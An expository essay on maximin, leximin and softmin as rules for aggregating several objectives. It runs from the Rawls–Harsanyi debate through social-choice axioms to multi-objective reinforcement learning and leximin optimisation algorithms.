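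This is a strong objection to maximin as a general rule for uncertain choices, but Rawls had already conceded that maximin is unsuitable as a general rule. The traveller has a good idea of the probabilities and cares a lot about doing better than the dull job, so the case fails two of his three conditions for using maximin. Harsanyi replies that maximin gives sensible advice only where maximising expected utility would give much the same advice. If so, Rawls's conditions identify cases where maximin does no harm, but they give no reason to prefer it to maximising expected utility.

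Harsanyi also denies that maximin avoids the need for probabilities. Suppose someone can have $100 if a candidate wins an election, or $100 if the candidate loses. Choosing the first bet shows that they give the candidate at least an even chance. In his view, a person who follows maximin likewise acts as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly certain. This isn't quite right, because different options can have their worst outcomes in different circumstances. If three options have payoffs of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in two circumstances, maximin picks (4, 4), yet no probabilities give (4, 4) the best average. Following maximin is closer to choosing against Rawls's enemy, who sees the decision first and then picks the circumstance, than to making a pessimistic forecast. A defender of expected utility is unlikely to consider that a more rational way to choose.

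A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with it. Harsanyi thinks that according to common sense the doctor should treat the otherwise healthy patient, and that according to the difference principle the doctor should treat the cancer patient, who is less fortunate.

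Whether maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient depends on what the scores measure. If they measure the years each patient has left, whoever misses the drug scores about zero, so the lowest score is about zero either way and maximin ranks the two options equally. Now suppose they measure welfare over a whole life. The healthy patient would score 90 with the drug and 50 without it, and the cancer patient would score 41 with it and 40 without it. The two profiles are then (90, 40) and (50, 41), and maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient.

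His next example avoids this complication. A society has some spare resources that it cannot divide. It can use them either to teach higher mathematics to someone with an exceptional gift and a passion for the subject, or to give remedial training to a person with a severe learning disability, who might learn to tie shoelaces. The second person is worse off whatever happens, so maximin requires the training, even if many people would have to go without higher education as a result.

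Rawls thought that favouring whoever gains more would treat the loser merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that if neither person had a prior right to a resource, giving it to the one who needs it more does not use the other. He added that if it did, denying one patient's large need to meet another's small one would be worse.

### Institutions, scale and class sizes

Rawls considered a similar difficulty. Maximin prefers (1/n, 1) to (0, n) for every n, so when n is a million it prefers (0.000001, 1) to (0, 1,000,000). In the social case, whether the better off received a billion dollars would depend on whether the worst off gained or lost a penny. Rawls answers that such choices do not arise among real institutions. He argues that in a competitive economy with equal liberties and open opportunities, larger rewards for some cover the costs of training or organisation, and so help those at the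 bottom as well.

That is a claim about how economies work, and it doesn't make the ranking of (0, n) and (1/n, 1) any less odd. It also doesn't help with the antibiotic, since curing one patient does nothing for the other. In 1974 Rawls answered that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", meant for institutions and not for a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". He argued that a country faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people when it decides whether its health service should favour patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill. He asked how many people would have to be affected before one moral principle replaced another.

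Harsanyi's reply succeeds against a distinction based on numbers alone. But Rawls also based his distinction on what the principle governs, because basic institutions shape people's prospects from birth and are hard to leave. This could justify a special rule for constitutions and property law, but it doesn't support maximin as a general method of choosing between options. Harsanyi accepted maximin as a useful approximation in work on income tax, where it needs less information about people's utilities. If a maximin study put the top rate at 50%, he would expect the utilitarian rate to be a little lower.

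The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a position between the two. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons to focus on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are unclear. The other is risk avoidance, giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known.

*Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) explains how Buchak's earlier work develops the second ground. We can calculate an expected value by starting with the lowest payoff and adding each further gain multiplied by the probability of receiving it. Buchak first applies a function r to these probabilities. For an even chance of 0 or 10, r(p) = p gives the ordinary expected value of 5, while r(p) = p² gives 2.5. If r turns every probability below 1 into zero, the result is 0, as under maximin.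 She argues that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and adopt the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. They would then choose a rule that gives more weight to the worse off but some weight to everyone.

Weithman objects that they could not do the calculation, because they would need to know how many people would end up in each social class under each principle. That depends on technology, labour markets and what people want from their jobs. To apply maximin, they would need to know only the prospects of the worst off. Buchak had asked what would follow if we did know this, for example that some arrangement always put 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of two others. She saw no reason for the veil to hide such facts, since they could not bias anyone towards their own interests. Weithman answers that if people behind the veil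 chose principles based on one society's class sizes, they would take for granted features of that society which we should be able to criticise using principles of justice.

If Weithman is right, the parties have a reason to use maximin for basic institutions even if they are only moderately cautious. He accepts that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources. Harsanyi's strongest examples against maximin concern questions of this kind.

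### When the parties are one agent's goals

Much of the case for maximin doesn't apply when the objectives are one agent's goals. Rawls accepts that a person may balance their own losses against their own gains, and he objects to utilitarianism for extending this way of choosing to a whole society. A goal can't veto an arrangement, and nobody owes it a justification. The agent also knows which goals it has, so no veil of ignorance hides the consequences of neglecting one.

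Harsanyi's complaint about absolute priority still applies. If two plans score (3, 9, 9) and (3.1, 4, 4) on cost, speed and reliability, maximin picks the second, giving up ten points across speed and reliability to gain a tenth of a point on cost. Rawls's replies don't help here, because the choice is small-scale and no economic institutions tie the three scores together.

The flight example is different because it is an objection to judging an option by its worst outcome, not by its worst objective. Suppose the traveller scores safety and job quality from 0 to 10 and uses expected scores. New York might get 10 for safety and 2 for job quality, and Chicago 9.9999 and 9. Maximin over these scores chooses Chicago. The traveller would refuse to fly only if the rule also used the worst outcome on each objective, which would reduce Chicago's safety score to 0.

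Maximin can be right when success depends on the weakest part. A chain holds only as much as its weakest link, so an engineer who scores each link by its strength should maximise the lowest score. Extra strength in the other links is worthless, much as gains above the minimum are in Rawls's second condition. Cost, speed and reliability seldom combine this way.

### The axioms that single out maximin

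Maximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, continuity, weak Pareto and Hammond equity. Hammond equity holds that a profile gets no worse when a lower score rises and a higher one falls, however far it falls, as long as the two stay in the same order.

The proof has two steps, which we can follow using the table. The first shows that B must beat A. Let w be (11, 11, 11, 11, 2), which is better than A on every objective, and let z be (3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3), which is worse than B on every objective. Four moves turn w into z, each lowering one of the 11s to 3.5 and raising the fifth score by 0.25. By Hammond equity, none of these moves makes the profile worse, so z is at least as good as w. Since B beats z and w beats A, B must beat A. The same construction works for any two profiles with different minimums.

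The second step shows that B and C must tie. If all of C's scores rise by a tiny amount, its minimum exceeds B's, so C wins by the first step. If they all fall by a tiny amount, C loses. Both results hold however small the change, so continuity rules out a strict preference between B and C. Continuity therefore prevents a rule with these properties from rewarding B for its four higher scores.

Hammond equity is the premise that a supporter of sums will reject, and some egalitarians may object to it too. It implies that (11, 11, 1000, 1000) is at least as good as (10, 100, 1000, 1000), although the Gini index of inequality rises from about 0.46 to 0.49. But the theorem still holds if the axiom is applied only where one score is the lowest and all the others are equal, as when w changes directly to z. Raising the lowest score and reducing the others equally then narrows the only gap between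 scores. The change is still controversial because the total falls from 46 in w to 17 in z.

### Distance from an ideal point

Engineers often use maximin in a form called Chebyshev scalarisation. They first set an ideal point z, made up of the best score on each objective, usually plus a small constant. They then choose the profile with the smallest value of

maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − uᵢ),

which is its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. This is maximin applied to the rescaled scores wᵢ(uᵢ − zᵢ).

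In the table, the best scores on the five objectives are (10, 10, 10, 10, 9). With equal weights and no added constant, the largest shortfalls from these scores are 8 for A, 5 for B, and 6 for both C and D, so B wins. No weighted sum puts B first, and plain maximin ties it with C and D. Measuring from the ideal point breaks the tie because B's lowest score is on the fifth objective, where the best score is 9 rather than 10.

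With suitable weights, the Chebyshev rule can select any profile on the Pareto front. For a target profile t, setting each weight to 1/(zᵢ − tᵢ) makes all of its weighted shortfalls equal 1. A rival does at least as well only if it scores at least as high as t on every objective, which no different profile can do when t is on the front. The small constant in z prevents division by zero where t has the best score. A weighted sum can't select profiles in a dent of the front, such as (4, 4) when the alternatives are (10, 0) and (0, 10). The Chebyshev rule picks (4, 4) whenever the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625 and the two weights add up to 1.

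The guarantee assumes that the planner can find the right weights and then the best profile for them. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested agents that had to learn by trial and error. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. They kept a separate estimate for each objective and combined the estimates with either a weighted sum or the Chebyshev rule. Shah and Jeewa trained an agent for every weighting on a grid with steps of 0.1 and averaged the results over ten trials.

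The first task was a version of Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine tries to reach valuable treasure in few steps, but the more valuable treasures are further away. Its Pareto front has ten solutions and is dented throughout. Shah and Jeewa tested 11 weightings, training for 400,000 steps on each. For comparison, they also ran Pareto Q-learning, which needs no weights because it learns many non-dominated solutions in one run. Hypervolume is the size of the region between the solutions and a fixed poor reference point. The last row shows how far the solutions found are from the true front.

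| | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | True front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |
| Distance from front | 4.123 | 3.611 | 0.137 | 0 |

Agents using the weighted sum found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. Agents using Chebyshev also found one solution in between, which varied from run to run. Under either rule, agents found other solutions during training and then lost them. Hypervolume differs little between the two rules, since the weighted sum reaches 97% of the true figure with only two of the ten solutions.

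The second task, Four-Room, has three objectives, one for each kind of shape the agent can collect on its way to a goal. Its true Pareto front is unknown, and the task was too large for Pareto Q-learning. With 64 weightings and 800,000 steps each, the weighted sum did better, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49 for Chebyshev. It also found more solutions, although Shah and Jeewa report 14 against 11 in their discussion and 12 against 9 in their results table. The weighted sum's solutions concentrated on collecting red circles, while most of the Chebyshev solutions balanced green triangles against blue squares.

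These results don't contradict the guarantee, because eleven evenly spaced weightings need not include a suitable one for each of ten solutions. Applying the rule one action at a time causes another problem. The agent compares only the rewards still to come with the ideal point, so a series of choices that each minimise the largest shortfall may not minimise it for the whole journey. A weighted sum avoids this problem because past rewards add the same amount to every option. Chebyshev's wider reach is therefore most useful to a planner who can compare complete profiles but cannot fill the dents in the front by choosing at random between policies.

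## Leximin, which breaks maximin's ties from the bottom up

To compare two profiles by leximin, sort each from lowest to highest and look for the first place where the two lists differ. The profile with the higher score there is better. Here are the four options again, sorted in this way and listed from best to worst under leximin:

| Option | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
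| B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 28 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 41 |

B, C and D tie under maximin because each has a lowest score of 4. Leximin ranks B above D because B's second-lowest score is 6 and D's is 5. D's three 9s give it the higher sum, 36 against 28, but they don't affect this ranking because leximin stops at the first difference.

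Leximin satisfies anonymity because two profiles with the same scores tie, regardless of which objective has which score. Unlike maximin, it also satisfies strong Pareto, because raising one score and lowering none raises at least one entry in the sorted list and lowers none.

Leximin differs from lexicographic priority, in which a planner ranks the objectives by importance and compares the options on each one only if they tie on all those before it. If the first objective ranks highest, A wins with its score of 10, and its 1 on the fifth objective makes no difference. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) defines leximin by applying this procedure to positions in the sorted list instead of to named people. Some papers on multi-objective learning also call a fixed order of named objectives "leximin", so it helps to check whether a paper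 sorts the scores first.

Unlike maximin, leximin can still rank options that all do equally badly on some objective. If we add a sixth objective on which all four options score 0, maximin ties all four, but leximin ranks them as before. Endriss calls this property separability, which means that if two profiles tie on an objective, their ranking doesn't depend on the score at which they tie. Leximin has this property because it compares two profiles by the lowest number that appears more often in one than in the other, and ranks the profile with fewer copies of that number higher. Adding the same score to both profiles adds one copy to each, so the comparison doesn't change.

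Maximin with ties broken by the sum selects D in the table, but it is not separable. It ranks (4, 9, 1) above (5, 5, 1), because the minimums tie and the sums are 14 and 11. If the third score rises to 10 in both profiles, the ranking reverses, because the minimums are then 4 and 5.

### Hammond's theorem

Hammond equity, which also appears in the axioms for maximin, concerns two profiles u and v that differ on only two objectives, i and j. Suppose that

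uᵢ < vᵢ ≤ vⱼ < uⱼ.

Hammond equity then requires v to be at least as good as u, even if the lower score rises from 1 to 1.01 and the higher one falls from 100 to 2.

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond, who acknowledged a debt to Steven Strasnick, showed that this axiom leads to leximin. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's version, leximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity.

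The proof is short for two objectives. Anonymity lets us write each profile with its lower score first. If one profile then scores at least as high in both positions and higher in one, strong Pareto ranks it above the other, as leximin does. This includes the case where only the lower scores tie.

The remaining case is a conflict, such as (4, 5) against (1, 100). Hammond equity implies that (3, 5) is at least as good as (1, 100), because the lower score rises, the higher one falls and they stay in order. Strong Pareto implies that (4, 5) is better than (3, 5), so (4, 5) is also better than (1, 100). The step through (3, 5) is necessary because Hammond equity alone would allow (4, 5) and (1, 100) to tie.

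With more objectives, we repeat the same move. To show that B must beat D, start from D's sorted profile and lower the 9s to 6 one at a time, raising the second-lowest score by 0.3 each time:

(4, 5, 9, 9, 9) → (4, 5.3, 6, 9, 9) → (4, 5.6, 6, 6, 9) → (4, 5.9, 6, 6, 6).

Hammond equity implies that no step makes the profile worse, although the sum falls from 36 to 27.9. B's sorted profile, (4, 6, 6, 6, 6), dominates the last profile, so B is better than D.

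### What each axiom contributes

A rule that uses leximin but breaks its remaining ties in favour of the first objective, so that (8, 3) beats (3, 8), satisfies the other two axioms but not anonymity. Besides ruling out such favouritism, anonymity lets the proof compare scores by their position in sorted order, regardless of which objective they belong to. That comparison makes sense only if a 4 on one objective is as bad as a 4 on another.

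Without strong Pareto, maximin also meets the remaining conditions, and so do much stranger rules. One such rule ranks profiles by the gap between their highest and lowest scores, with smaller gaps better. It satisfies anonymity and Hammond equity, but it puts C first because all of C's scores are 4, even though both B and D dominate C. Leximin never favors lowering a score merely to make the profile more equal.

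Without Hammond equity, the plain sum also satisfies the remaining axioms. Hammond equity gives leximin its absolute priority for low scores, and d'Aspremont and Gevers call it controversial because the higher score's loss can be any multiple of the lower score's gain. They contrast it with the Pigou–Dalton principle, which supports moving points from a higher score to a lower one only when the gain equals the loss. The sum satisfies the weak form of that principle, since an equal transfer leaves the total unchanged. Someone whose concern for equality extends only to equal transfers therefore doesn't have to accept leximin.

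Bertil Tungodden showed in 1999 that limiting the priority to very low scores can still lead to leximin at all score levels. Suppose that, at the first position where two sorted profiles differ, the profile with the higher score must be preferred only if at least one of the two scores there is below a tenth of its own profile's average. Together with anonymity and strong Pareto, this much weaker requirement implies full leximin.

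Comparing (4, 5) with (3, 7) shows how the priority extends to cases the restricted requirement doesn't directly cover. Neither profile's lower score is below a tenth of its average, so the requirement doesn't apply directly. But (3, 100) is better than (3, 7) by strong Pareto, and its average is 51.5, so its 3 counts as really low. The requirement therefore makes (4, 5) at least as good as (3, 100), and so better than (3, 7).

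This problem arises because "low" is defined relative to an average that other scores can raise, so a fixed threshold avoids it. A planner could cap every score at 2, apply leximin to the capped scores and break ties by the sum of the original scores. This rule satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto and gives absolute priority to scores below 2, but unlike leximin, it ranks (3, 7) above (4, 5).

Some arguments for leximin don't depend on Hammond equity. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson derived the rule in 1988 from other axioms, including one about duplicated individuals that is closely related to replication invariance.

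### Leximin or the sum

Although the sum and leximin can rank options differently, both satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto and separability. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) shows that the choice between them can depend entirely on which comparisons between scores are meaningful.

If we can compare gains on different objectives but not score levels, adding 100 to every option's score on one objective should leave the ranking unchanged. This requirement, anonymity and strong Pareto together imply ranking options by the plain sum of their scores.

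If we can compare levels but not the sizes of gains, applying the same increasing function to every score, such as squaring them when they are all positive, should leave the ranking unchanged. If we also require anonymity, strong Pareto and separability, only leximin and its mirror image, leximax, remain. Leximax compares the highest scores first, and a minimal equity condition rules it out.

The second result follows from how little information levels provide. If only the order of the scores matters, a rule must treat the conflict between (4, 5) and (1, 100) like the one between (4, 5) and (3.9, 5.1), because in both the second profile has the lowest and the highest of the four scores. In such conflicts, the rule must always prefer the profile with the higher minimum, always prefer the one with the higher maximum, or always declare a tie. Strong Pareto excludes ties, because (4, 5) and (3,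 5) would both tie with (1, 100), and so with each other, although (4, 5) is better than (3, 5).

D'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that this is an argument for leximin when information is scarce, because they thought that once we compare people's welfare, comparing levels is not really easier than comparing gains. They considered it most natural to allow both comparisons, and ended by asking which rules would then remain.

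*Leximin and utilitarian rules* (Gevers and Deschamps, 1978) covers the case where both levels and gains are comparable. The ranking then only has to stay the same when we change the unit and zero point of all objectives in the same way, as when we convert every temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. This requirement is much weaker than the previous two, but with three or more objectives, adding anonymity, strong Pareto and separability still leaves only three possibilities: leximin, leximax, and rules that follow the sum whenever two sums differ. Rules of the last kind may break ties between equal sums, for example by leximin. If we replace anonymity with a weaker symmetry condition, the sum can have unequal positive weights.

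The result is striking because there seems to be so much room between the sum and leximin. Each of the familiar compromises violates one of the axioms:

- The product of the scores depends on the zero point. It ranks (4, 4) above (1, 9), by 16 to 9, but after we add 100 to every score it ranks the second profile higher, by 11,009 to 10,816.
- Softmin depends on the unit, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as making the sharpness β ten times larger.
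- Rank-weighted sums, which give each score a weight according to its position in the sorted list, violate separability unless all the weights are equal, because changing a tied score can change the positions of the others.

A planner who finds leximin too extreme and the sum too insensitive to low scores has to give up one of these requirements. Separability may be the easiest to relax. d'Aspremont and Gevers report a result by Udo Ebert that requires it only when the change leaves every objective at the same rank. Together with anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and invariance to a common change of unit and zero, this weaker requirement yields the rank-weighted sums with positive weights.

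### Sudden reversals and the missing formula

Requiring continuity is enough to rule out leximin. D beats C because their lowest scores tie at 4 and D's second-lowest score is higher. If D's first score falls from 4 to 3.999, C wins, although D still has 9 on three objectives where C has 4. Any smaller fall would also reverse the ranking. Maximin changes from a tie to ranking C higher, but D's maximin value falls by only 0.001.

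No real-valued function of the profile, even a discontinuous one, can reproduce leximin's ranking when scores can be any real numbers. Suppose there were such a function f. For each number x between 0 and 1, leximin ranks (x, 3) above (x, 2), so there is a gap between f(x, 2) and f(x, 3). If y is also between 0 and 1 and is larger than x, leximin ranks (y, 2) above (x, 3), so the gap for y lies entirely above the gap for x. Every gap contains a rational number, and since the gaps don't overlap, each contains a different one. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, so f can't exist.

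The problem disappears if scores come in steps. If each of five scores is a whole number from 0 to 10, we can read the sorted profile as a five-digit number in base 11, which is a rank-weighted sum with weights 14,641, 1,331, 121, 11 and 1. It gives B 67,348, D 66,416, C 64,420 and A 29,281, which is the leximin order. The first weight has to be this large because one extra point on the lowest score must outweigh ten extra points on each of the other four, which together add 14,640. With finer steps or more objectives, the weights soon become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic.

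Leximin's lack of a formula also matters when outcomes are uncertain. A planner cannot combine the objectives' scores into one number for each outcome and then average those numbers. The usual alternative is to average each objective's score across outcomes first and then apply leximin to the averages.

### Computing a leximin optimum

With a short list of options, sorting the profiles is enough. But an engineer dividing capacity among a network's users has a continuous range of options and needs an optimisation program, or solver, to search it. The natural plan is to maximise the lowest score, fix it, then maximise the next-lowest, and so on.

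A naive version fixes every objective that is lowest in the solver's first solution. This goes wrong when several solutions have the same minimum. In the four-sided region from Grand-Clément's example, the best possible minimum is 1, and every profile from (1, 1) to (1, 2) achieves it. If the solver returns (1, 1), the planner fixes both objectives at 1 and stops, although (1, 2) is better.

To avoid this, the planner fixes only the saturated objectives, which cannot rise above the current minimum without pushing another objective below it. In the example, the first objective is saturated because it cannot exceed 1. The second can reach 2, so the planner leaves it free and maximises it in the next round.

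This method works when every mixture of two attainable profiles is also attainable. Otherwise, there may be no saturated objective to fix. For example, if the only options are (1, 3) and (3, 1), the best minimum is 1, but either objective can reach 3 while the other stays at 1, so neither is saturated.

Small numerical errors can cause the same failure. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two objectives that share a total of 1, so the optimum is (0.5, 0.5). If the solver reports 0.49 as the best minimum, each objective can still reach 0.51 while the other has 0.49, so neither looks saturated and the program may never stop.

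A method by Włodzimierz Ogryczak and Tomasz Śliwiński fixes positions in the sorted list of scores rather than named objectives. It first maximises the lowest score, then the sum of the two lowest without reducing that score, then the sum of the three lowest, and so on. In the four-option table, the first step leaves B, C and D, which all have a lowest score of 4. Their two lowest scores add up to 10, 8 and 9 respectively, so the second step selects B.

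Sums are easier for a solver to handle than positions. The two lowest scores add up to at least 9 exactly when every pair of scores does, and each of those conditions is linear in the scores. The number of groups to check grows rapidly, reaching more than 155 million for groups of 15 out of 30 objectives. Ogryczak and Śliwiński avoid listing them by using the fact that the sum of the t lowest scores is the largest value, over all numbers y, of

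t·y − Σⱼ max(0, y − uⱼ).

For D and t = 2, setting y = 5 gives 10 − 1 = 9, which equals 4 + 5. This formulation needs only n + 1 extra variables for each t.

### Approximate leximin

If the solver is inexact, we need to decide what counts as nearly leximin-optimal. Hartman and colleagues show that two obvious definitions fail. Suppose the optimum is (1, 2, 3) and we allow an error of 10%. The first definition accepts any profile whose sorted scores are at least 90% of these, such as (0.9, 1.8, 2.7). But once we accept 0.9 as the lowest score, (0.9, 1000, 1000) may also be attainable, and (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) is far worse than that.

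The second definition instead requires each score to be at least 90% of the best available, given the shortfalls already accepted at lower positions. The second-lowest score must then be at least 900, so (1, 2, 3), the exact optimum, would not count as approximately optimal.

Their own definition rejects a profile only if some rival is substantially better. With a 10% tolerance, the rival must score more than 1/0.9 times as high at some position and at least as high at every earlier position. This accepts both (1, 2, 3) and (0.9, 1000, 1000) but rejects (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), which loses to (0.9, 1000, 1000). Even a small tolerance can therefore accept profiles with very different sums, and the planner needs another reason to choose between them.

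Errors at each step do not accumulate as the number of objectives grows. If the solver achieves at least a fraction α of the best value at each step, the final profile is leximin-optimal to within a factor of α²/(1 − α + α²). For α = 0.9, this factor is about 0.89.

Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, call a set of attainable profiles stable if an arbitrarily small loss of accuracy at each step cannot make an iterative method fail. Every convex polytope is stable, but some closed and bounded convex sets are not. On stable sets, the profile that maximises softmin approaches a leximin optimum as β grows.

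### Lotteries over options

Leximin is often harder to optimise than the sum when the options are indivisible. Suppose we give several indivisible goods to several people, and each person's score is the total value they place on what they receive. To maximise the sum, we give each good to whoever values it most. Maximising the lowest score, which leximin requires, is already NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

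Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, show that this difference disappears if the planner can choose a lottery over the options and judge it by its expected scores. Their method finds a leximin-optimal lottery by repeatedly calling a solver that maximises the weighted sum for any non-negative weights. The number of calls grows only polynomially with the number of objectives. If the solver guarantees a fraction α of the best weighted sum, the lottery is leximin-optimal to within the same factor.

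Lotteries over options fill in the non-convex parts of the Pareto front, as randomly mixing policies does. We still need to find the right weights and the right mixture of tied options.

To do this, Hartman and colleagues write the search as a linear program with one variable for each option's probability. There may be too many options to list, so they use the dual program, which has one constraint for each option instead. Each constraint requires a certain weighted sum of the option's scores to be at most 1. The method uses the solver to find the option with the highest weighted sum, because if that option satisfies its constraint, all the others do too. If it doesn't, the method uses the violated constraint to adjust the weights. The final lottery gives positive probability to only a manageable number of options.

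One of their applications is an event with limited space, where groups will come only if all their members get in. Suppose there are three places, two groups of two people and one person on their own. There is room for the single person and one pair, but not for both pairs. A planner who maximises the expected number of groups admitted could always choose the same pair. Leximin gives each pair a chance of one half and admits the single person for certain. Maximin also gives each pair one half, but it allows the planner to turn the single person away half the time, even though there is room.

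The method requires non-negative scores and an option that scores 0 on everything. The lottery it produces is leximin-optimal before the draw, but the option drawn may not be. Among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), leximin picks (4, 4) if the planner must choose a single option. If the planner can use a lottery, leximin picks an even chance of the first two, which has expected scores of (5, 5), although one objective will certainly end up with 0. When people are competing for places at an event, a fair chance may be the most they can reasonably expect. An agent that must keep every objective above some level on a single occasion still has to solve the harder problem of choosing one option without a lottery.

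## Softmin and other smooth compromises

In the four-option table, the plain sum picks A despite its score of 1, and leximin picks B although D has 8 more points in total. Softmin has a setting, the sharpness β, that lets a planner move between these two extremes. It ranks profiles by

S = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(−βuᵢ),

where β is positive. We can read each term exp(−βuᵢ) as a penalty, which shrinks towards zero as the score rises and grows quickly as it falls. The best profile has the smallest total penalty. The logarithm and the factor −1/β turn that total into a number on the scale of the scores, with higher being better.

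To find out what a point is worth, we differentiate S with respect to one score:

∂S/∂uᵢ = exp(−βuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−βuⱼ).

These rates are always positive, so softmin satisfies strong Pareto. They add up to 1, so they work like the weights in a weighted sum, except that they change with the scores. Dividing the rate for objective i by the rate for objective j shows that a point on i is worth exp(β(uⱼ − uᵢ)) points on j. In option A the fifth score is 1 and the others are 10, so a point on the fifth objective is worth e^0.9 ≈ 2.5 points on any other at β = 0.1, and e⁹ ≈ 8,100 points at β = 1. If the fifth score rose to 10, the exchange rate would be one for one. These exchange rates hold only for small changes, because any change alters the gap between the scores.

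### Which option wins at each sharpness

At β = 0.1, each of A's four 10s contributes a penalty of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and its 1 contributes e^−0.1 ≈ 0.905. The total is 2.376, whose logarithm is 0.866, so S is −8.66. The same calculation for the other options and for two higher values of β gives:

| Option | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | −10.53 | 3.57 | 3.96 |
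| C | −12.09 | 2.39 | 3.20 |
| D | −9.15 | 3.67 | 3.94 |
| Winner | A | D | B |

Softmin gives the same ranking as the sum (A, D, B, C) at β = 0.1 and the same ranking as leximin (B, D, C, A) at β = 2. At β = 1 it ranks D first, which neither the sum nor leximin does.

D overtakes A near β = 0.175. At β = 0.17 the total penalties are 1.574 for A and 1.584 for D, so A is still ahead. At β = 0.18 they are 1.496 and 1.487.

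For the switch from D to B, we need the β at which their penalties are equal:

exp(−4β) + exp(−5β) + 3 exp(−9β) = exp(−4β) + 4 exp(−6β).

The penalty for the shared score of 4 cancels. Multiplying what remains by exp(6β) gives

exp(β) + 3 exp(−3β) = 4.

The left side reaches 4 at β of about 1.374. D wins below that value and B wins above it. C never wins, because B and D dominate it.

Softmin can also pick options that no weighted sum selects because they lie in a dent in the Pareto front. For example, among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), it picks (4, 4) once β exceeds about 0.08.

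### The two ends of the range

When β is close to zero, exp(−βu) is approximately 1 − βu, so the total penalty is approximately n minus β times the sum of the scores. The profile with the highest sum then has the smallest penalty. If two profiles have the same sum, the next term, β²u²/2, gives the smaller penalty to the one with the smaller sum of squares. Softmin therefore ranks (4, 4) above (2, 6) however small β is, whereas the plain sum ranks them equally.

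As β grows, the lowest score's penalty eventually outweighs the rest, and S approaches the minimum, with an error of at most (ln n)/β. For large enough β, softmin ranks any finite set of options as leximin does, including options that maximin ties. For example, B, C and D all have a lowest score of 4, and their values of S all approach 4, but softmin ranks them B, D, C at every finite β above 1.374.

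We can see why by cancelling the scores that two profiles share, as with the 4s of B and D. Leximin prefers the profile that doesn't contain the lowest remaining score. If that score is m, and every remaining score in the preferred profile is at least m + g, the worse profile has a penalty of at least exp(−βm) and the better one has at most n penalties of exp(−β(m + g)) each. The better profile therefore wins if n·exp(−βg) is below 1, which means β > (ln n)/g. For B against D, four 6s remain against a lowest score of 5, so any β above ln 4 ≈ 1.386 is enough. The actual switch happens at a slightly lower β because D's three 9s also add small penalties.

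The bound depends on the gap g, so no fixed β can reproduce leximin when scores may be arbitrarily close together. Leximin ranks C above D as soon as D's first score falls from 4 to 3.999, but softmin does so only when β exceeds about 1,609. Most planners will probably count this difference as an advantage of softmin, since a thousandth of a point hardly justifies giving up 9s for 4s.

### Another function with the same name

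Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, combines a language model's scores on principles such as factuality and toxicity. One of the formulas, which Williams calls "soft max-min", is the weighted average

F = Σ wᵢuᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−uⱼ/T).

The temperature T corresponds to 1/β, and the weights are the partial derivatives of softmin we found earlier. Both functions tend to the minimum as T falls to zero, and programmers call either one softmin. But F can fall when a score rises. At T = 1, for example, F is about 0.24 for the profile (0, 2) and only about 0.03 for (0, 5).

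Differentiating F shows when this happens:

∂F/∂uₖ = wₖ [1 − (uₖ − F)/T].

The bracket is negative whenever uₖ is more than T above F. Raising a score adds to the average in proportion to the score's weight, but it also shifts weight to the other, lower scores. Once the score is far enough above the average, the second effect is larger, so F falls. For profiles of the form (0, x) at T = 1, F rises until x is about 1.28 and then falls towards zero.

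F therefore violates strong Pareto. It also violates weak Pareto, because raising both scores of (0, 2) to get (0.1, 5) lowers F from 0.24 to 0.14. With five objectives and T = 1, F is 4.34 for D and 4.60 for (4, 5, 5, 5, 5), although D dominates that profile. An agent that maximised F could therefore increase it by lowering a score that was already high.

The two functions are related by F = S + TH, where H is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. At T = 1, going from (0, 2) to (0, 5) raises S by 0.12 but lowers H by 0.33, so F falls by about 0.2.

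Williams states that a combining function must be monotonic in each score, so that raising a score can't help at one level and hurt at another. F doesn't meet this condition, although it cannot fall when a score rises as long as the highest and lowest scores differ by no more than T. Williams also lists the mean minus λ times the variance, which has the same defect. With λ = 1, raising the second score in (0, 1) to 2 lowers the value from 0.25 to 0. For small β, softmin ranks profiles approximately by their mean minus β/2 times their variance, so this formula approximates softmin reasonably well when scores are close together. The approximation fails when they are far apart, which is when the planner most needs a rule.

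### Concave sums and power means

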